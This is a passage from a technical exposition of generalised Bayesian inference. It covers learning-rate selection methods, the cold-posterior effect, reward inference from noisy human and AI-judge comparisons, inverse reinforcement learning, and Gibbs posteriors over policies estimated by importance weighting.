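SafeBayes, an algorithm that Peter Grünwald introduced in 2012, chooses η by testing predictions. For each candidate value, it computes the posterior from the first i − 1 data points and records the expected loss on point i of a hypothesis drawn from that posterior. It repeats this for every i, adds up the losses, and selects the η with the lowest total.

Suppose one spam filter errs only on the first email and another errs on the second and third. With equal priors, the expected losses on the three emails at η = 1 are 0.5, 0.73 and 0.5, for a total of 1.73. At η = 0 the total is 1.5. The loss is higher at η = 1 because the posterior shifts too much weight to the second filter after the first email, and that filter then errs on the second. If the second filter keeps making mistakes, η = 1 soon has the lower total loss.

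SafeBayes deliberately scores a random draw from the posterior, not the posterior's average prediction. Wu and Martin (2020) explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that a mixture of wrong models can predict better than the best single one. Ordinary Bayesian updating can then keep weight on poor hypotheses whose errors cancel. A random draw doesn't benefit from this cancellation, so SafeBayes penalises that weight.

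De Heide and colleagues give an example in which a flexible curve made of sine and cosine waves is fitted to 50 data points. The correct curve is flat at zero. A coin toss decides whether each point is ordinary noise around that line or sits exactly at the origin, so about half the data contains no noise. The model assumes equal noise everywhere, and the standard posterior fits wiggles to the noisy points, even though the noiseless points might seem to make the problem easier. At η = 0.25, a value that SafeBayes can learn from the data, the curve is close to flat.

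The price is up to n posterior computations for every candidate η. Perrotta tried a cheaper method, which computes the posterior on half the data and picks the η with the lowest average loss on the other half. In her regression experiments it did about as well as SafeBayes and ran faster. She also derived a formula that explains when to stop raising η. The held-out loss changes with η at the rate

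−Cov_q(L_train(h), L_test(h)).

Increasing η helps as long as hypotheses that do better on the first half of the data also tend to do better on the second. Once the covariance between performance on the two halves reaches zero, increasing η further only fits noise.

Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, needed a method that takes even less computation, because their model of how word meanings change over time can take hours to fit. Their method applies when the loss is a negative log-likelihood. For each candidate η, they draw parameters from the posterior, simulate a dataset from each draw, and compute the log-likelihood of each simulated dataset under the parameters that produced it. They then compare these log-likelihoods with that of the real data under the average parameters. The real data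 fits worse than nearly all the simulations if η is too small, and better if the model overfits. They choose the smallest η at which at least 10% of the simulations fit worse than the real data.

The method improved predictions over η = 1 in every example they tried, but they call the work exploratory, offer no guarantee, and say it is easy to construct cases where the method fails. The 10% threshold is just one that worked on their data.

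### Intervals that cover the truth

Martin and Syring (2022) argue in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* that the value of a Gibbs posterior depends on how reliable its conclusions are over repeated samples. They do not find coherence a compelling reason to use one. In their view, η should be set so that a 95% credible region, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, contains the true risk minimiser in 95% of datasets.

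Wu and Martin illustrate the target with an example in which the model estimates the mean of Gaussian data but assumes the wrong standard deviation. If the model assumes σ and the true value is σ*, the correct η is (σ/σ*)². For σ = 1 and σ* = 2, that is 0.25. At η = 1, a 95% credible interval would be half as wide as it should be and would contain the true mean only 67% of the time.

In practice σ* is unknown, and many losses have no σ at all. Generalised posterior calibration, which Syring and Martin published in 2019, estimates the coverage by the bootstrap. The observed data stands in for the population and the best-fitting parameter θ̂ stands in for the truth. For a 95% region the steps are:

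1. Compute θ̂ from the data.
2. Create several hundred new datasets by drawing n points from the data with replacement.
3. At the current η, compute the credible region for each new dataset.
4. Count the share of regions that contain θ̂.
5. Raise η if the share is above 95%, lower it if the share is below, and return to step 3 with a smaller adjustment.

Other methods set η with a formula instead of running a bootstrap. Holmes and Walker choose η so that the expected information gain from prior to posterior equals what it would be if the model were true. Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior's large-sample spread to that of a particular bootstrap, and *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes another way to match the two.

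### How the methods compare

Wu and Martin ran calibration, SafeBayes and the methods of Holmes and Walker and of Lyddon and colleagues on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. For linear regression, they simulated 1,000 datasets per setting and made the noise depend on one of the predictors, a dependence the model ignored. In the severe case, the noise was a hundred times larger at one end of that predictor's range than at the other. They also simulated 500 datasets per setting for the medical problem of finding the cutoff on a diagnostic measure that best separates patients who felt a treatment worked from those who did not. They estimated the cutoff with a misspecified logistic regression and with a Gibbs posterior whose loss was one for each misclassified patient. That loss has no usable derivatives, so only calibration and SafeBayes could be used with it.

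The table gives the average η and the coverage of nominal 95% regions at n = 400.

| Problem | Calibration | SafeBayes | Holmes and Walker | Lyddon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, mildly uneven noise | 0.94, 95% | 0.93, 94% | 0.99, 94% | 0.99, 94% |
| Linear regression, severely uneven noise | 0.53, 95% | 0.78, 84% | 0.89, 81% | 1.25, 69% |
| Cutoff by logistic regression, severe misfit | 0.82, 24% | 0.89, 29% | 1.00, 23% | 0.95, 24% |
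| Cutoff by Gibbs posterior, mildest setting | 0.29, 95% | 0.98, 59% | – | – |
| Cutoff by Gibbs posterior, severest setting | 0.23, 96% | 0.97, 62% | – | – |

When the model is nearly right, the choice of method hardly matters. In the severe regression, the four methods estimated the coefficients equally accurately and differed only in how much uncertainty they reported. Changing η could not fix the logistic regression, because its posterior was centred on the wrong cutoff and η alters an interval's width much more than its location. Dropping the logistic model corrected the location, and calibration could then correct the width.

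In the mildest setting, SafeBayes's coverage for the cutoff fell from 81% at n = 100 to 59% at n = 400. Over that range, its intervals shrank by a factor of 2.4, while the typical error of its estimates shrank by a factor of only 1.5. Calibration compensated by lowering η from 0.50 to 0.29, and its intervals at n = 400 were more than twice as long as those of SafeBayes.

SafeBayes was not designed for this test, and a simple case shows why it does badly. Suppose the posterior for a mean is centred on the sample average at every η. When a random draw from the posterior is used to predict a new point, the expected squared error is the sum of the noise variance, the squared error of the sample average and the posterior variance. Only the posterior variance depends on η, and it falls as η rises, so the narrowest posterior has the lowest predictive loss. Wu and Martin limited SafeBayes to values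 up to 1, but Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, allowed values up to 10, and coverage was only 51% to 54% even in a regression where the model was correct.

In Tanaka's simulations, calibration typically needed between 1,000 and 10,000 bootstrap posterior fits per dataset. His own method needs two fits and calibrates one chosen quantity, such as a single regression coefficient. The first fit, at a provisional η, gives the posterior variance U of that quantity and an estimate W of how much its posterior mean would vary from one dataset to another. W is computed from the rate at which the posterior mean changes when each data point is given slightly more weight. For point i, this rate is −η times the posterior covariance between the quantity and the loss on that point. The second fit uses η multiplied by U/W.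 In the earlier example of estimating a mean with squared error, U is 1/(2ηn) and W is about 1/n, so a single step reaches the correct η of 0.5 from any starting point.

With severely uneven noise and 800 data points, Tanaka's intervals covered the true coefficient 96% of the time, compared with 95% for bootstrap calibration and 26% for SafeBayes. In a median regression with 100 data points, his method's coverage was only 90%, while bootstrap calibration's was 95%. Tanaka's theory guarantees correct coverage in large samples under regularity conditions. Bootstrap calibration had no formal proof when Wu and Martin wrote.

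Tanaka also points out that the correct η depends on the quantity of interest. Because η rescales the whole posterior, a value that gives the interval for one coefficient its stated coverage can leave the interval for another too narrow.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

Most of the evidence so far favours η at or below 1, but several teams have found that Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over the network's weights, often predict better when η is above 1. This is called the cold-posterior effect because the temperature T = 1/η is then below 1. It is puzzling because η = 1 gives predictions with the lowest average log-loss if the prior and likelihood are correct and the computation is exact.

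The term "cooling" covers two operations. Tempering raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T, as in a Gibbs posterior. Cooling in the strict sense raises the prior to that power too. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, cooling to T = 0.5 is the same as tempering to T = 0.5 and halving the prior variance. An experiment that cools the whole posterior therefore cannot show by itself that the data should have had more weight.

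One proposed cause is a poor prior. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the effect in Q-learning, where an agent learns the value of each available action. Lower temperatures clearly went with higher scores on a set of simplified Atari games, and the paper connects this to misspecified priors. The effect can also reverse. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) predicts from a solvable model that the best η is above 1 when the prior is narrow and below 1 when it is broad, and it found the same pattern in a neural network trained to generate data.

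A likelihood that assumes too much noise would also favour a large η. In Wu and Martin's Gaussian example, if the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 0.5, the correct η is 4. Carefully checked image labels may likewise be less noisy than a standard classification model assumes.

A large η can also compensate for an approximate posterior, even when the exact posterior needs no correction. People often replace a network's exact posterior with a mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that cooling can correct the resulting predictions. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9. Their sum then has a variance of 0.2, but the mean-field approximation gives 0.38. Cooling with η = 1.9 restores 0.2. The same cooling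 harms predictions that depend on the difference between the weights, because the true variance of the difference is 3.8 and the mean-field approximation already reduces it to 0.38.

In wide networks, the data can have no effect on the mean-field approximation's predictions. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) proves, for a simple linear network under one condition on its inputs, that beyond a certain width the best mean-field approximation has no active neurons and its predictions revert to those of the prior. The paper then studies lowering the temperature as the width grows, which gives the data more weight.

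PAC-Bayes theory does not settle how large λ should be. Pitas and Arbel note that Catoni's formula for the best λ usually implies a small value, but the formula holds the posterior fixed, whereas raising λ changes it. In their analysis, a larger λ lowers the training-loss term of the bound and raises the term for unlucky data, and which effect is larger depends on the problem. Very concentrated posteriors can predict well. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* compared large networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones, and found that their training errors at small η predicted which would do well on new data.

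A large η is not always better for networks. *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) restricts a network's parameters to a low-loss path and downweights the likelihood, because the posterior otherwise clusters around the best fit and gives overconfident predictions.

The cold posterior effect is real in some settings but has no single explanation, and an η that helps in one network may not help in another. *Priors Matter* cites a proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering stops affecting predictions. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because an agent starts with almost no data and decides what to try next using its own uncertainty, which a cold posterior understates by design.

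## Inferring a reward function from noisy comparisons

When the data are a judge's comparisons, the Bradley–Terry log-loss gives a Gibbs posterior over reward functions. Write aᵢ for the option the judge preferred in comparison i and bᵢ for the one the judge rejected. The loss of a reward function r and the posterior are then

L(r) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−(r(aᵢ) − r(bᵢ))/τ)) and q(r) = π₀(r) exp(−ηL(r)) / Z.

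A reward function that strongly agrees with a choice loses almost no weight. If it instead puts the rejected option ahead by a wide margin m, its weight is divided by about exp(ηm/τ). At η = 1 the resulting distribution is a belief posterior, as explained earlier.

Suppose two reward functions have equal prior probability. Reward 1 puts summary A above summary B by one unit, and reward 2 puts B above A by one unit. A wins seven of ten independent comparisons. With τ = 1 and η = 1, each win for A multiplies the odds of reward 1 by e and each loss divides them by e. The four net wins give odds of e⁴, or 55 to 1, and a posterior probability of 98%. Halving η makes each comparison count half as much, so the odds fall to e² and the probability to 88%. Doubling τ instead has the same effect, because each answer from a noisier judge multiplies or divides the odds by only e^(1/2).

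### Discounting the data or doubting the judge

The two changes give the same odds here only because the two rewards have opposite margins on every pair, which makes the odds depend on η and τ only through the ratio η/τ. Most pairs of reward functions don't have this property. Suppose a steep reward puts A above B by 2 and a shallow one does so by 0.5, again with equal priors and seven wins for A out of ten.

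| Setting | Predicted wins for A, steep reward | Predicted wins for A, shallow reward | Posterior probability of the steep reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1, τ = 1 | 88% | 62% | 26% |
| η = 0.5, τ = 1 | 88% | 62% | 37% |
| η = 1, τ = 2 | 73% | 56% | 59% |

With equal priors, halving η does not change which hypothesis is most probable. Doubling τ changes what each reward predicts, and the steep reward becomes the most probable because its new prediction of 73% is close to the observed 70%.

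The two parameters therefore correct for different problems. If a database error had recorded every answer twice, setting η = 0.5 would exactly undo the duplication. If the judges were tired and chose more erratically than expected, the analyst should raise τ.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding five to every reward does not change it. Judges usually compare language models' answers to the same question, and when they do, adding a different constant for each question does not change the loss either. If a reward model scores a good poem at 3 and a good tax answer at 7, these comparisons give no reason to think the tax answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between options connected by similar training comparisons.

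It also states the classical condition for estimating the remaining differences by maximum likelihood, which is that a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. If A had won all ten comparisons with B, the loss would keep falling as A's advantage grew, and no finite estimate would be best. A posterior still exists in that case, but the prior largely determines the size of A's estimated advantage.

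Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward. Only r/τ enters the loss, so a judge's 88% rate of picking A could come from a strong preference with a lot of noise or a weaker one with less. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models a person's reward as a weighted sum of several scores and fixes the scale by convention, with weights that are nonnegative and add to one. If the fitted ratios of weight to τ are 2, 1 and 1, they add to 4, so τ is 0.25 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Estimating the individual weights also requires comparisons in which the scores vary separately. If two scores always rise and fall together, the choices determine only their combined effect.

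The convention fixes the units, but the analyst cannot use it to determine whether one person's preferences are more intense than another's. This matters when pooling data from people who choose with different amounts of care.

Richer noise models make the ambiguity worse. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own mean reward and noise level. Multiplying all the means and noise levels by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper proves that two additional constraints on individual responses, which it calls anchors, are enough to identify the means and noise levels, and it recovers them in a simulation.

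*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward difference times the judge's attention, plus a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer. If A wins 70% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85. That figure could come from an attentive judge with a reward difference of 0.85, a half-attentive judge with a difference of 1.7, or a judge with no preference but a default of 0.85 towards A. The paper proves that when the defaults can take any value, every reward function can fit the data perfectly, including one that ranks the options backwards. When the defaults are zero but attention varies freely between pairs, the data determine at most the order of the options in each pair. More comparisons don't help, because two explanations with the same likelihood keep their prior odds however much data is collected.

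The prior therefore needs to be chosen with care, and it can be centred on a hand-written reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn a correction to such a function from comparisons. They penalise any correction to a pair that the original function already ranks as the judge does. Where it disagrees with the judge, they penalise changes to the preferred behaviour's score, so the method mostly lowers the score of the rejected one. The penalty works much like a Gaussian prior centred on zero correction, although they compute a single estimate rather than a posterior.

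### Learning from demonstrations

People also reveal what they value by acting. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's formulation of 2000 assumed a demonstrator who always acts optimally, which makes a single slip enough to rule out the true reward. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced the Bayesian version, which starts from a prior over reward functions and treats better actions as more probable. A soft-optimal demonstrator in state s chooses action a with probability

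exp(Q_r(s, a)/τ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_r(s, a′)/τ),

where the value Q_r(s, a) is the immediate reward plus what the demonstrator can expect afterwards. The product of these probabilities over the observed actions is the likelihood. The denominator depends on r, so leaving it out would break the normalisation test and change the posterior.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) describes two accounts of behaviour that lead to this rule. In one, the demonstrator maximises reward plus τ times the entropy of the policy. In the other, which economists have used since the 1980s, the demonstrator maximises exactly, but the reward includes temporary influences that the analyst cannot see. If the effects of those influences on reward follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are given by the same softmax.

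A demonstration can give much more evidence about a reward function than a comparison, because the person chooses one option over many alternatives at once. Suppose a person picks one of 100 paths across a room. One reward function gives that path a value of 3 and all the others 0, so with τ = 1 it predicts the choice with probability 17%. A second gives every path the same value and predicts the choice with probability 1%. The demonstration favours the first by 17 to 1, whereas preferring the same path to a single alternative would favour it by only 1.9 to 1. However, to use the demonstration this way, the analyst has to know which paths the person considered.

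Demonstrations leave even more of the reward undetermined. Suppose someone turns left out of an office 73% of the time. Turning left might itself be worth one unit more than turning right, or a café at the end of the left corridor might be worth one unit. Ignoring discounting, both rewards predict the same behaviour, but if the café moves to the right-hand corridor, the first still predicts 73% left turns and the second predicts 27%. Van der Laan et al. show that the log of the observed choice probabilities is always a reward that explains the behaviour. This reward gives correct differences in value between policies in the same environment. To single out one reward, an analyst needs a further assumption, for example that doing nothing is worth zero in every state.

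The computation is also heavier. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) notes that each reward function a sampler tries requires planning to find out how the demonstrator would have behaved under it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to handle larger problems by fitting an approximate posterior instead.

### Labels flipped at random

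Under the Bradley–Terry model, most mistakes occur when the two options have similar rewards. Real datasets also contain misclicks and misread instructions, which can reverse a label even when one option is clearly better. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts simulated teachers that make these two kinds of mistake and notes that the careless teacher produces labels that no reward function can explain.

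If each label flips with probability ε after the judge has chosen, a choice that had probability p under the Bradley–Terry model appears in the data with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. This lies between ε and 1 − ε, however large the reward difference. With η = 1, one label can therefore shift the log-odds between two reward functions by at most log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, this means the odds change by at most a factor of 9. Without flips there is no limit, and one label can cut the weight of a reward function that favors the rejected option by ten units by a factor of about 22,000.

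Suppose the true reward difference between A and B is 6, but A wins only 18 of 20 comparisons because two labels were entered wrongly. If differences of 1 and 6 have equal prior probability, the plain Bradley–Terry posterior makes a difference of 1 about 44 times as probable as the true difference. If the likelihood instead assumes that each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.1, the true difference is about 14 times as probable as a difference of 1.

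Another remedy changes the loss. Oliveira, Steinberg and Bonilla (2025), in *Generative Bayesian Optimization*, use a correction that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024. Write ℓ(+) for the loss on the recorded label and ℓ(−) for the loss on its reverse. The corrected loss is

((1 − ε) ℓ(+) − ε ℓ(−)) / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the clean labels, so it removes the bias from a point estimate. For a posterior, it is a poor substitute for the flip likelihood. In the example, it exactly equals the loss of 20 clean wins, and the resulting Gibbs posterior at η = 1 favours the true difference by 500 to 1. The correction also multiplies each label's influence by 1/(1 − 2ε), whereas the flip likelihood limits that influence. Because the corrected loss also fails the normalisation test, η would need separate calibration.

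### How reward models respond to label noise

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public dataset of paired chatbot answers after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. One model had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at 16% swapped labels for the small model and at 33% for the large one. Accuracy changed little. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and the small model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% swapped.

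The flip formula accounts for the mismatch. Flips move every choice probability towards one half, but a flip rate below 50% never moves it past one half, so enough data still reveals the order of the options. Flips also shrink large log-odds proportionally more than small ones. With ε = 0.1, a pair that the judge would decide the same way 99% of the time keeps 46% of its log-odds, while a 60% pair keeps 80%. A model trained without allowing for flips therefore learns a distorted reward that no single change to τ can correct.

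*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the labels with random ones. A random label matches the original about half the time, so this makes fewer labels wrong than flipping the same share would. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs, was 84% with clean labels, 80% with a quarter replaced and 76% with half replaced. With every label random, it was 53%, close to guessing.

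The effect of label errors depends heavily on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, the small model changed its ranking of 23% of pairs. Swapping the 30% with the smallest margins changed 40%, nearly as many as the 44% for a model trained on pure noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley–Terry noise altered 34% of 300,000 labels, and the predicted scaling trend still held with a slightly looser fit. The two results are compatible because Bradley–Terry noise, which also falls mainly on close pairs, reverses each of them less than half the time, so the errors average out. Wu reversed every close pair, and more data of that kind would reinforce the wrong order.

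It is unclear whether human errors resemble the harmless kind. In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and then justify their choice, but 200 times secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. The participants didn't object to 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many of the original choices were not firmly held, though it doesn't measure a flip rate, since the experimenter made the swaps. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

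### Ignored features and biased judges

A judge may attend carefully to some features of an option and overlook others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this in people teaching a robot arm. Someone who shows the robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright but forget about its distance from a bystander. The paper's model gives each feature its own consistency parameter, which multiplies the feature's weight in the choice probability. A parameter of zero means the person ignored the feature.

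Using a single τ gives misleading estimates for such a person. If the person ignores the bystander in the demonstrations, the ordinary posterior assigns increasing probability to the bystander not mattering. The choices alone determine only the product of weight and consistency, so the robot needs outside information to separate the two. Merker and colleagues first use a statistical test to find the features the person neglected in the demonstrations, then make the prior flat for those features while keeping what the robot learned about the rest. They also tell the person which feature to watch in the next comparison, so the robot doesn't have to guess what the person is attending to.

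AI judges are cheap, but their errors tend to be systematic. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the judge's log-odds as the human reward difference plus a bias term that depends on features such as style. Human labels follow the same model without the bias. Whether the two sets of labels together can separate reward from bias depends on which pairs are compared. Suppose the judge adds a bonus for length and the more helpful answer is always longer by the same amount. The judge's labels then reveal only the sum of helpfulness and bonus, however many labels are collected. If half the pairs instead have answers of equal length, those pairs provide all the usable information about helpfulness.

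Calibrating the judge beforehand offers limited protection. Over a varied reference set, the judge's preference for longer answers may favour the better answer as often as the worse one and so cancel out. A rule that then picks unusual comparisons can upset that balance, so that the bias no longer cancels out.

### Judges who disagree

Pooled comparisons can be cyclic even when each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. In the pooled data, A beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A two times out of three. No reward function fits these results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each contest is a difference in rewards, so the three log-odds must add to zero around the loop, but here they add to 3 log 2. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers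 the same reward, and the posterior concentrates on that fit as data accumulate, even though every judge prefers some answers to others.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this cycle to examine how a reward model's features affect the fit. It splits the model's excess loss into an embedding loss, which arises when the features do not distinguish two answers, and an agreement cost, which arises when the visible preferences form cycles. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost. In experiments with ratings of jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

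Richer features that keep the distinctions made by coarse features can express every reward the coarse features can, so switching to them cannot raise the lowest achievable total. If the total does rise, the cause must be the fitting procedure or restrictions on the reward. In the three-answer example, the total is 0.057 per comparison whether or not the features separate A from C. The whole excess is agreement cost if they do and embedding loss if they don't, so removing the features that separate A from C hides the disagreement but does not resolve it.

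A more direct approach is to allow different judges to have different reward functions. The nonparametric method for learning from demonstrations sorts people into groups, each with its own reward function, and infers the number of groups from the data.

### Posteriors for neural reward models

A standard reward model is a single network fitted by minimising L(r). *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the model's scores do not indicate how well the data support them. An approximate posterior over the network's parameters can provide this information.

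The cheapest approach keeps the network fixed except for its last layer. The reward is then a weighted sum of features, r(x) = θ·φ(x), and the loss is smooth and convex in θ. With dᵢ for the difference between the features of the two options in comparison i, the Gaussian approximation from earlier has covariance

(Λ + (η/τ²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ)⁻¹,

where Λ is the inverse covariance of a Gaussian prior and pᵢ is the fitted probability of the choice. An evenly matched pair contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0.25, and a pair with a margin of 3τ contributes 0.045. The prior keeps the matrix invertible even when the comparisons never vary some feature. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this method to a language model's final layer of about 512 parameters, after ordinary training has finished. The approximation treats the features as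 known, so it leaves out any doubt about whether the network has learned the right ones.

Ensemble methods train several networks, or several final layers, from different initial weights and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared the accuracy and calibration of ensembles with those of last-layer and similar Gaussian methods on language reward models. The size of the underlying model and its prior training mattered most. Models already tuned to predict rewards worked better as a starting point than the generic pretrained models used in most earlier studies, which suggests that good features matter more than the choice of approximation.

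In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a Gaussian posterior over 200 directions in parameter space and update it after every label with an extended Kalman filter. Each update uses only the newest label, while the methods they compare against retrain on all the labels so far. They test their method on 12 simulated control tasks, with 12 random seeds per task and 60 comparisons per run.

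| Compared with | Result for the Kalman filter |
|---|---|
| All four rivals, averaged over tasks | equal or better fit to held-out comparisons |
| Ensemble of five networks | about 5 times faster |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer | more than 40 times faster |
| All four rivals, one task | lowest calibration error; second-lowest squared error of the predicted probabilities |

These networks had only two layers of 64 units, and the labels came from a simulated Bradley–Terry judge. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted held-out choices well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement that a single Gaussian cannot represent. Policies trained on the different methods' rewards also ended with similar performance.

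### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A comparison yields at most one bit of information, so choosing the questions carefully helps when human time is scarce. The usual criterion is expected information gain, which is the entropy of the answer as predicted by the whole posterior, minus the posterior average of the answer's entropy given the reward function.

With the two mirror-image rewards equally probable and τ = 1, asking about A and B gains 0.16 bits. The posterior gives each answer a probability of one half, but most of that uncertainty is the judge's own noise. Asking about a pair that each reward separates by three units, again in opposite directions, gains 0.72 bits. Asking about a pair that is tied under both rewards gains nothing, even though the answer is just as unpredictable. Picking the most unpredictable comparison therefore wastes questions on pairs whose answers are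 mostly noise. Across the five posterior approximations that Zhou and Biyik tested, information gain was the only criterion that did at least as well as random questions every time.

Du and colleagues found the same weakness in choosing by entropy. They used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and verdicts from 17 AI judges. Each trial combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 AI labels. They measured the regret of the policy each fitted reward would produce, relative to a reward fitted to separate human votes.

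| How the AI-judged comparisons were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most informative about the reward, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Most informative after allowing for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Allowing for the judge's bias cut regret by 29%, but regret here depends on a fitted reward, and accuracy on new human choices was almost the same as with random selection. Du and colleagues also show that the bias-aware rule can do worse than the one that ignores bias when there is too little past data to learn the judge's bias.

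In simulated robot tasks, Merker and colleagues' modified prior automatically steered the questions towards neglected features, because the uncertainty lay there. Averaged over 20 configurations, it improved the reward recovered by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with a posterior that took the demonstrations at face value. In a study with 12 people, both the prior and the hints about what to watch helped significantly, although the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features. In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, performance with hints peaked after a few questions and then declined, since people who attend to a single feature never reveal how they would trade it against the others.

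## Weighting policies by the reward they earn

A reward function lets us score policies, so the hypothesis can be a policy, or the parameters w of a network that chooses actions. Its loss is regret, which is the best achievable average return minus the policy's average return. The return is the total reward from one episode, usually with later rewards discounted.

Estimating regret is harder than counting a spam filter's mistakes because a policy's actions affect what happens next. Episodes recorded under one policy therefore do not directly show what another would have earned, whereas the same batch of emails can be used to test every filter, since a filter's verdict does not change which emails arrive.

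### Estimating regret from other policies' episodes

Elliott and colleagues deal with this by reweighting the recorded episodes, as described earlier, a method called importance weighting. Let P_w(x) be the probability that policy w produces episode x. Let g(x) be the episode's shortfall, meaning the best average return from its starting state minus the return it earned. If the network can represent an optimal policy, the regret of w is the average of g over w's own episodes. Multiplying and dividing by P_b(x), the episode's probability under the recording policy b, gives

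G(w) = Σₓ P_w(x) g(x) = Σₓ P_b(x) × [P_w(x)/P_b(x)] × g(x).

The last expression is an average over b's episodes. Each recorded episode therefore gives an unbiased estimate of w's regret, which is its shortfall times P_w(x)/P_b(x). For episodes x₁, …, xₙ recorded by policies b₁, …, bₙ, the cumulative loss and the Gibbs posterior are

L(w) = Σᵢ [P_w(xᵢ)/P_bᵢ(xᵢ)] g(xᵢ) and q(w) = π₀(w) exp(−ηL(w)) / Z.

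The ratio of probabilities does not require a model of the environment. An episode's probability is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of its starting state, the chance of each response by the environment, and the policy's probability p_w(aₜ|oₜ) of each action aₜ given the observation oₜ. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so everything else cancels:

P_w(x)/P_b(x) = Πₜ p_w(aₜ|oₜ)/p_b(aₜ|oₜ).

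The shortfall g(x) still depends on the environment because it includes the best average return from the starting state. An error in that return changes the Gibbs posterior, even if it shifts every episode's shortfall by the same constant. The constant is multiplied by the importance weights, whose sum over the recorded episodes differs between policies, so it doesn't cancel as a constant added to every hypothesis's loss would.

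Because the weight is a product over time steps, its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose an episode consists of ten presses in the two-button problem, each bad press adds one unit of regret, and a fair coin flip determined every recorded press. For a policy that always presses the bad button, only episodes with ten bad presses have nonzero weight. Such an episode has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and a weight of 1,024. The estimate is correct on average, but with 1,000 recorded episodes there is a 38% chance that none of them has ten bad presses. In that case, the worst possible policy has an estimated regret of zero, the same as the best.

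Weights also become large when the recording policy rarely takes an action that the new policy favours. An action with a probability of 0.001 under b and 0.5 under w multiplies the weight by 500. If b never takes the action, the data contain no information about its consequences. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well recorded data cover the states that a target policy would visit. A large coefficient means more data are needed, even if the problem is otherwise simple. When it is infinite, reliable improvement from the recorded data is impossible without further assumptions.

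### The trade-off between regret and complexity

Elliott and colleagues prove that Watanabe's expansion of the free energy extends to this posterior near a local minimum w₀ of the regret. The complexity penalty is again λ log n, where λ is now the local learning coefficient of the regret function. As before, a simple policy can have more posterior probability than a better but more complex one until the number of data points, here episodes, reaches a critical value n*. With η = 1, and ignoring the smaller terms, n* satisfies

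n*/log n* = (difference in λ)/(difference in regret per episode).

The theorem requires g(x) ≥ 0 for every episode that some policy could produce, which means that no episode may earn more than the best average return from its starting state. The condition holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails for a slot machine that pays 0 or 2 with equal chance, because a single pull can earn 2 while the best average is 1.

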